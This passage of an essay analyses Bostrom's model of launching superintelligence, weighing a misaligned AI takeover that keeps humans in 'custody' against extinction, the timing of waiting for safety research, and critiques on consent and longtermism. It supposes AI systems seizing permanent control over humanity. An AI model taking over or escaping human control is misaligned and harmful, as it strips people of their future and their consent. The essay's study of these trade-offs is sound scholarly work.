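Custody with ordinary lifespans doesn't meet this condition unless life in it is better than life now. If half of all people survive, each survivor would need 80 ordinary-quality years to make up for the other half's deaths, or 114 years at a quality weight of 0.7. Even if nobody died, 40 years at 0.7 would be worth 28 ordinary years, well short of 40. If custody spared everyone and left their lives unchanged, it would only just meet the condition.

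Greatly extended lives change the result. If half of all people survive and live 1,400 years, with each year under custody valued at 0.7, v is 490, more than twelve times the 40 they would have without superintelligence. If half survive, custody can match that 40 with only a 5.5 per cent chance that survivors live 1,400 years and a 94.5 per cent chance that they live 40. If extra years are worth progressively less, the required chance of 1,400 years is about 14 per cent.

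One can therefore defend "plausibly as high as 100%" only if one thinks misaligned AI has an appreciable chance of giving its captives very long lives. The survival estimates Bostrom cites aren't evidence of this, because an AI might spare people and still let them age.

The condition also doesn't depend on how the years are shared. With 1,400 years per survivor and a weight of 0.7, the average would be about 40 years even if only 4 per cent of the population survived. A launch that was sure to kill 24 people in every 25 would then be as good as never launching.

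### Waiting for safer AI

The 98 per cent threshold applies only when the alternative is never to launch. Bostrom spends most of the paper on a different choice, in which people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. But in the model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year before superintelligence can save them.

If the risk shrinks at a constant rate r, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

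(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of dying now and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Suppose that a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and that this chance falls by a twentieth each year. The best policy is to wait 8.8 years, until the risk is 32 per cent. If safety research cuts the risk by a fifth each year instead, people should hold out for 10 per cent. Someone who can wait should therefore be much stricter than the go-or-never threshold suggests.

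Adding custody multiplies the acceptable risk at launch by 1,400 ÷ (1,400 − v). With ordinary custody, where v is 14, the acceptable risk rises by 1 per cent and the 8.8-year wait shortens by about ten weeks, so people have almost no reason to hurry. They have a strong reason if half of all people survive a takeover and live 1,400 years at a quality of 0.7, because the acceptable risk then rises to 49 per cent and the wait shrinks to five months.

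The model's rule is to launch once the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of research brings that level closer, so the launch isn't postponed forever. One reader had suspected it would be, because if a three-year delay is best today, and people next year also have 40 years left, three more years might be best then. Real institutions may be less consistent than the model. In a footnote, Bostrom worries that the people in charge will always be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group will have reasons to wait.

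In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is a few years at most. A longer wait makes sense when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly but steadily. In a more detailed version of his model, safety progress is fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

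In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) applies the waiting condition to an AI company whose regulator doesn't know how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The regulator wants to cap both the monthly danger and the delay, since a long delay would let a rival catch up. In Gan's main scenario, a full-speed race over 18 months has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The company can instead put all its computing power into safety first, then follow the same path of development using a smaller share of what is by then a larger supply. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to stay within both limits, the risk falls to 8 per cent and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

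Catastrophe in Gan's model means an irreversible loss of human control, so a gentle custody counts the same as extinction. Presentists would separate them. If every catastrophe killed everyone, lowering the risk by 67 percentage points would save each existing person 27 of their 40 remaining years in expectation. If half survived in custody at a weight of 0.7, it would save about 17. (Both figures assume ordinary lifespans under human control.)

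### Preventing takeovers and preventing deaths

The better custody is for existing people, the less preventing it benefits them. If custody spares 65 per cent of them, and the survivors' lives have a quality weight of 0.7, it preserves the equivalent of 169 billion of existing people's 372 billion remaining years. Preventing custody would then save the other 203 billion, while preventing extinction would save all 372 billion. If custody spared everyone at a weight of 0.9, preventing it would save only 37 billion.

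Under the same gentle custody, turning an extinction into a takeover with survivors saves 169 billion ordinary years in the first case and 335 billion in the second, nine times as much as preventing the custody altogether.

Two invented projects show how this changes priorities. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20 per cent and a quarter of takeovers kill everyone. The first project lowers the chance of takeover to 18 per cent. The second leaves that chance unchanged but lowers the share of takeovers that end in extinction from 25 to 10 per cent, perhaps by training AI systems to care at least slightly about people even if the rest of their training fails. With custody worth 169 billion years, the first project saves 4.9 billion years in expectation and the second 5.1 billion, so a presentist should be almost indifferent between them. A totalist would usually prefer the first by a wide margin,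 because the second still leaves the long future under AI control if a takeover happens.

Money spent on preventing takeovers also buys less on these views than money spent on preventing extinction. Lewis's estimated cost per life-year, about $6,100 after correcting the number of years at stake, rises to about $9,300 if the average takeover would leave people with a third of their welfare. This assumes that the same spending would reduce either risk by the same amount.

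The comparison changes if human control would bring 1,400-year lives. A takeover that leaves each person 14 years would then deprive them of 1,386, almost as many as one that kills everyone. Each percentage point of takeover risk reduces an existing person's life expectancy by about 14 years, a third of an ordinary remaining life. With so many years at stake, presentists who would accept a 98 per cent risk rather than never launch should still make great efforts to reduce it.

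### Who gets the years

One reader objected to Bostrom's footnote about the expected fraction of deaths. Suppose someone could give 3 per cent of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. In expected years of life, this is the same as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. Most people would find the first deal horrifying. The reader argued that the second is worse if future generations matter even slightly, because under the first the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants. If so, anyone who rejects the first deal should also reject the second.

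Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that the paper later considers distribution and the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the results were identical. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance still ends in extreme inequality, which many egalitarians oppose. The reader answered that high risks are also acceptable in the later models, such as the 32 per cent risk after a wait of 8.8 years.

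The reply about inequality works for extinction, in which everyone dies, but not for custody, in which some people die and others may live for centuries. A takeover with few survivors would resemble the deal with the 3 per cent, and the 4 per cent whose survival raises the threshold to 100 would be the ones who benefit. Giving less weight to each extra year reduces the problem a little, since the survivors would then have to make up about a tenth of the population. Someone who thinks it wrong to trade many early deaths for a few very long lives should judge a takeover by how it distributes years of life as well as by the average.

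Success might also benefit only a few. Suppose a successful launch gives 1,400 years to one person in ten and leaves the rest with 40. The average is 176 years, which gives a threshold of 77 per cent if failure kills everyone and 84 per cent if half survive in custody. But nine people in ten gain nothing from success, so for them no risk is worth taking.

Even if the gains are equal, people of different ages should accept different risks. The invented ten-year-old has 68 years left and the invented 75-year-old has 12. If success gives each of them another 20, the child should accept a risk of death of up to 23 per cent and the 75-year-old up to 63 per cent. If custody would preserve 35 per cent of each person's remaining welfare, these limits rise to 31 and 72 per cent.

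Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. He considers one view that points the other way, the "full cup" stance, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Custody with ordinary lifespans would then preserve most of what matters for anyone it spared. A successful launch would have much less to offer, so the acceptable risk would probably fall. Bostrom rejects the stance because people's doubts about living past 70 may be doubts about living with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure.

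### Other ways to live longer

The high thresholds assume that people have no other route to a long life. Readers proposed enhanced human intelligence, longevity medicine developed without superintelligence, and cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later). One reader complained that the paper calculates what would happen if death rates fell but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

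Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. But he pointed out that progress has been slow and expensive treatments might not reach most people. He thought current cryonic methods might already work, but almost nobody uses them. Waiting also leaves people exposed to war and other disasters.

Even an unlikely medical breakthrough affects the calculation. If people had a 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence, and otherwise lived ordinary lifespans, the value of never launching would rise from 40 years to 108. If a takeover killed everyone, the threshold would then fall from 97 to 92 per cent, a change several times as large as the one percentage point that ordinary custody adds.

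### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds it striking that Bostrom now counts only existing people, given that his earlier work on far-future people helped to found longtermism. Haggstrom calls the limits stated in Bostrom's paper a "deniability clause", because they let Bostrom disown any reckless recommendation as merely the output of a calculation. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they put off to a future that may never come.

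Haggstrom also argues that the models misrepresent the people whose lives they count. Most people would not accept a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, let alone 95 per cent, for the chance to live to 1,000. They care about more than their own welfare, and many want humanity to continue. It would be paternalistic to override those wishes on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests.

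People might give a refusal of this kind because they don't believe in the 1,000-year life, don't want it, or care more about their children. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since some people would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and others would hurry for the sake of their parents. That argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to go on, but a presentist who holds a desire theory of well-being can include this wish too, because the people who have it are alive now.

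Counting people's aversion to a takeover itself lowers the threshold only slightly. Suppose that each person would give up four of their 40 years to prevent a takeover, even if it would not affect their daily life. That lowers v from 14 to 10. The threshold then falls from 98.1 to 97.8 per cent if success brings 1,400 years, and from 43 to 40 per cent if it brings 60.

Consent is harder to fit into the formula. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks anyone building superintelligence should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Replying to another reader's similar complaint, Bostrom said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He added that the actual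 decision is unlikely to come from a fully legitimate process.

That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't refute Haggstrom's requirement. Custody makes consent more important, because someone might agree to risk death for a much longer life but refuse to risk living under AI rule, and nobody could withdraw their agreement after a takeover.

### Whether leniency discredits the two views

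If AI systems took over, spared everyone and left their lives as good and as long as before, the outcome would be no worse in terms of welfare on presentism and necessitarianism. If the AIs also cured ageing, the takeover would be better, on these views, than never building them. Many people would reject a theory with this implication, because humanity would have permanently lost its future and nobody would have agreed to it.

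One of Bostrom's critics went further and compared people who take the person-affecting view to someone who doesn't mind whom they kill to go on living. The comparison would fit someone who counted only themselves, but it is unfair to presentists, who give every existing person equal weight. The same critic argued that this reasoning would have told every past generation to stake everything on slim hopes of immortality. For 1,400-year lives, it would have done so only if the chance of success was above 2.9 per cent, and no elixir ever offered a chance that high. But the same reasoning would easily justify the gamble for a one-in-a-thousand chance of living a million years. The objection is therefore sound against anyone who adds up years without limit, but much weaker against anyone who discounts distant years heavily.

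Bostrom told critics that he would not endorse the stance all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. He also described it as a caucus in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure which ethical theory is right gives each one influence over the decision in proportion to its credibility. This requires first working out what each theory implies, which Bostrom noted he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

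His critics replied that governments also plan for nuclear waste and the climate far beyond present lifetimes, and that any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if they lived out their days happily. The evidence on public opinion is mixed. Stefan Schubert and colleagues reported in 2019 that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly, but more do when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. Critics also objected to the paper's tone, because it presents the surgery analogy as the right one without adding that it is right only if future people don't count.

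The defence by components is a good one, but accepting it removes most of the leniency. If a fuller ethics counts the loss of humanity's future as a further loss from any takeover, equal to k ordinary years for each existing person, the acceptable risk becomes 1,360 ÷ (1,386 + k). When k is 1,400, equal to one very long life each, the threshold falls from 98 to 49 per cent. When k is 14,000, it falls to 9 per cent. Both values of k are small compared with the 75 million future lives per living person that some longtermists have in mind. Because k applies to every takeover, whether or not anyone survives, it doesn't change the gap between custody and extinction.

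A modest concern for the future also delays the best time to launch. One reader adapted Bostrom's timing model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, the wait lengthens from 8.8 years to nearly 22, and the risk at launch drops from 32 to 16 per cent.
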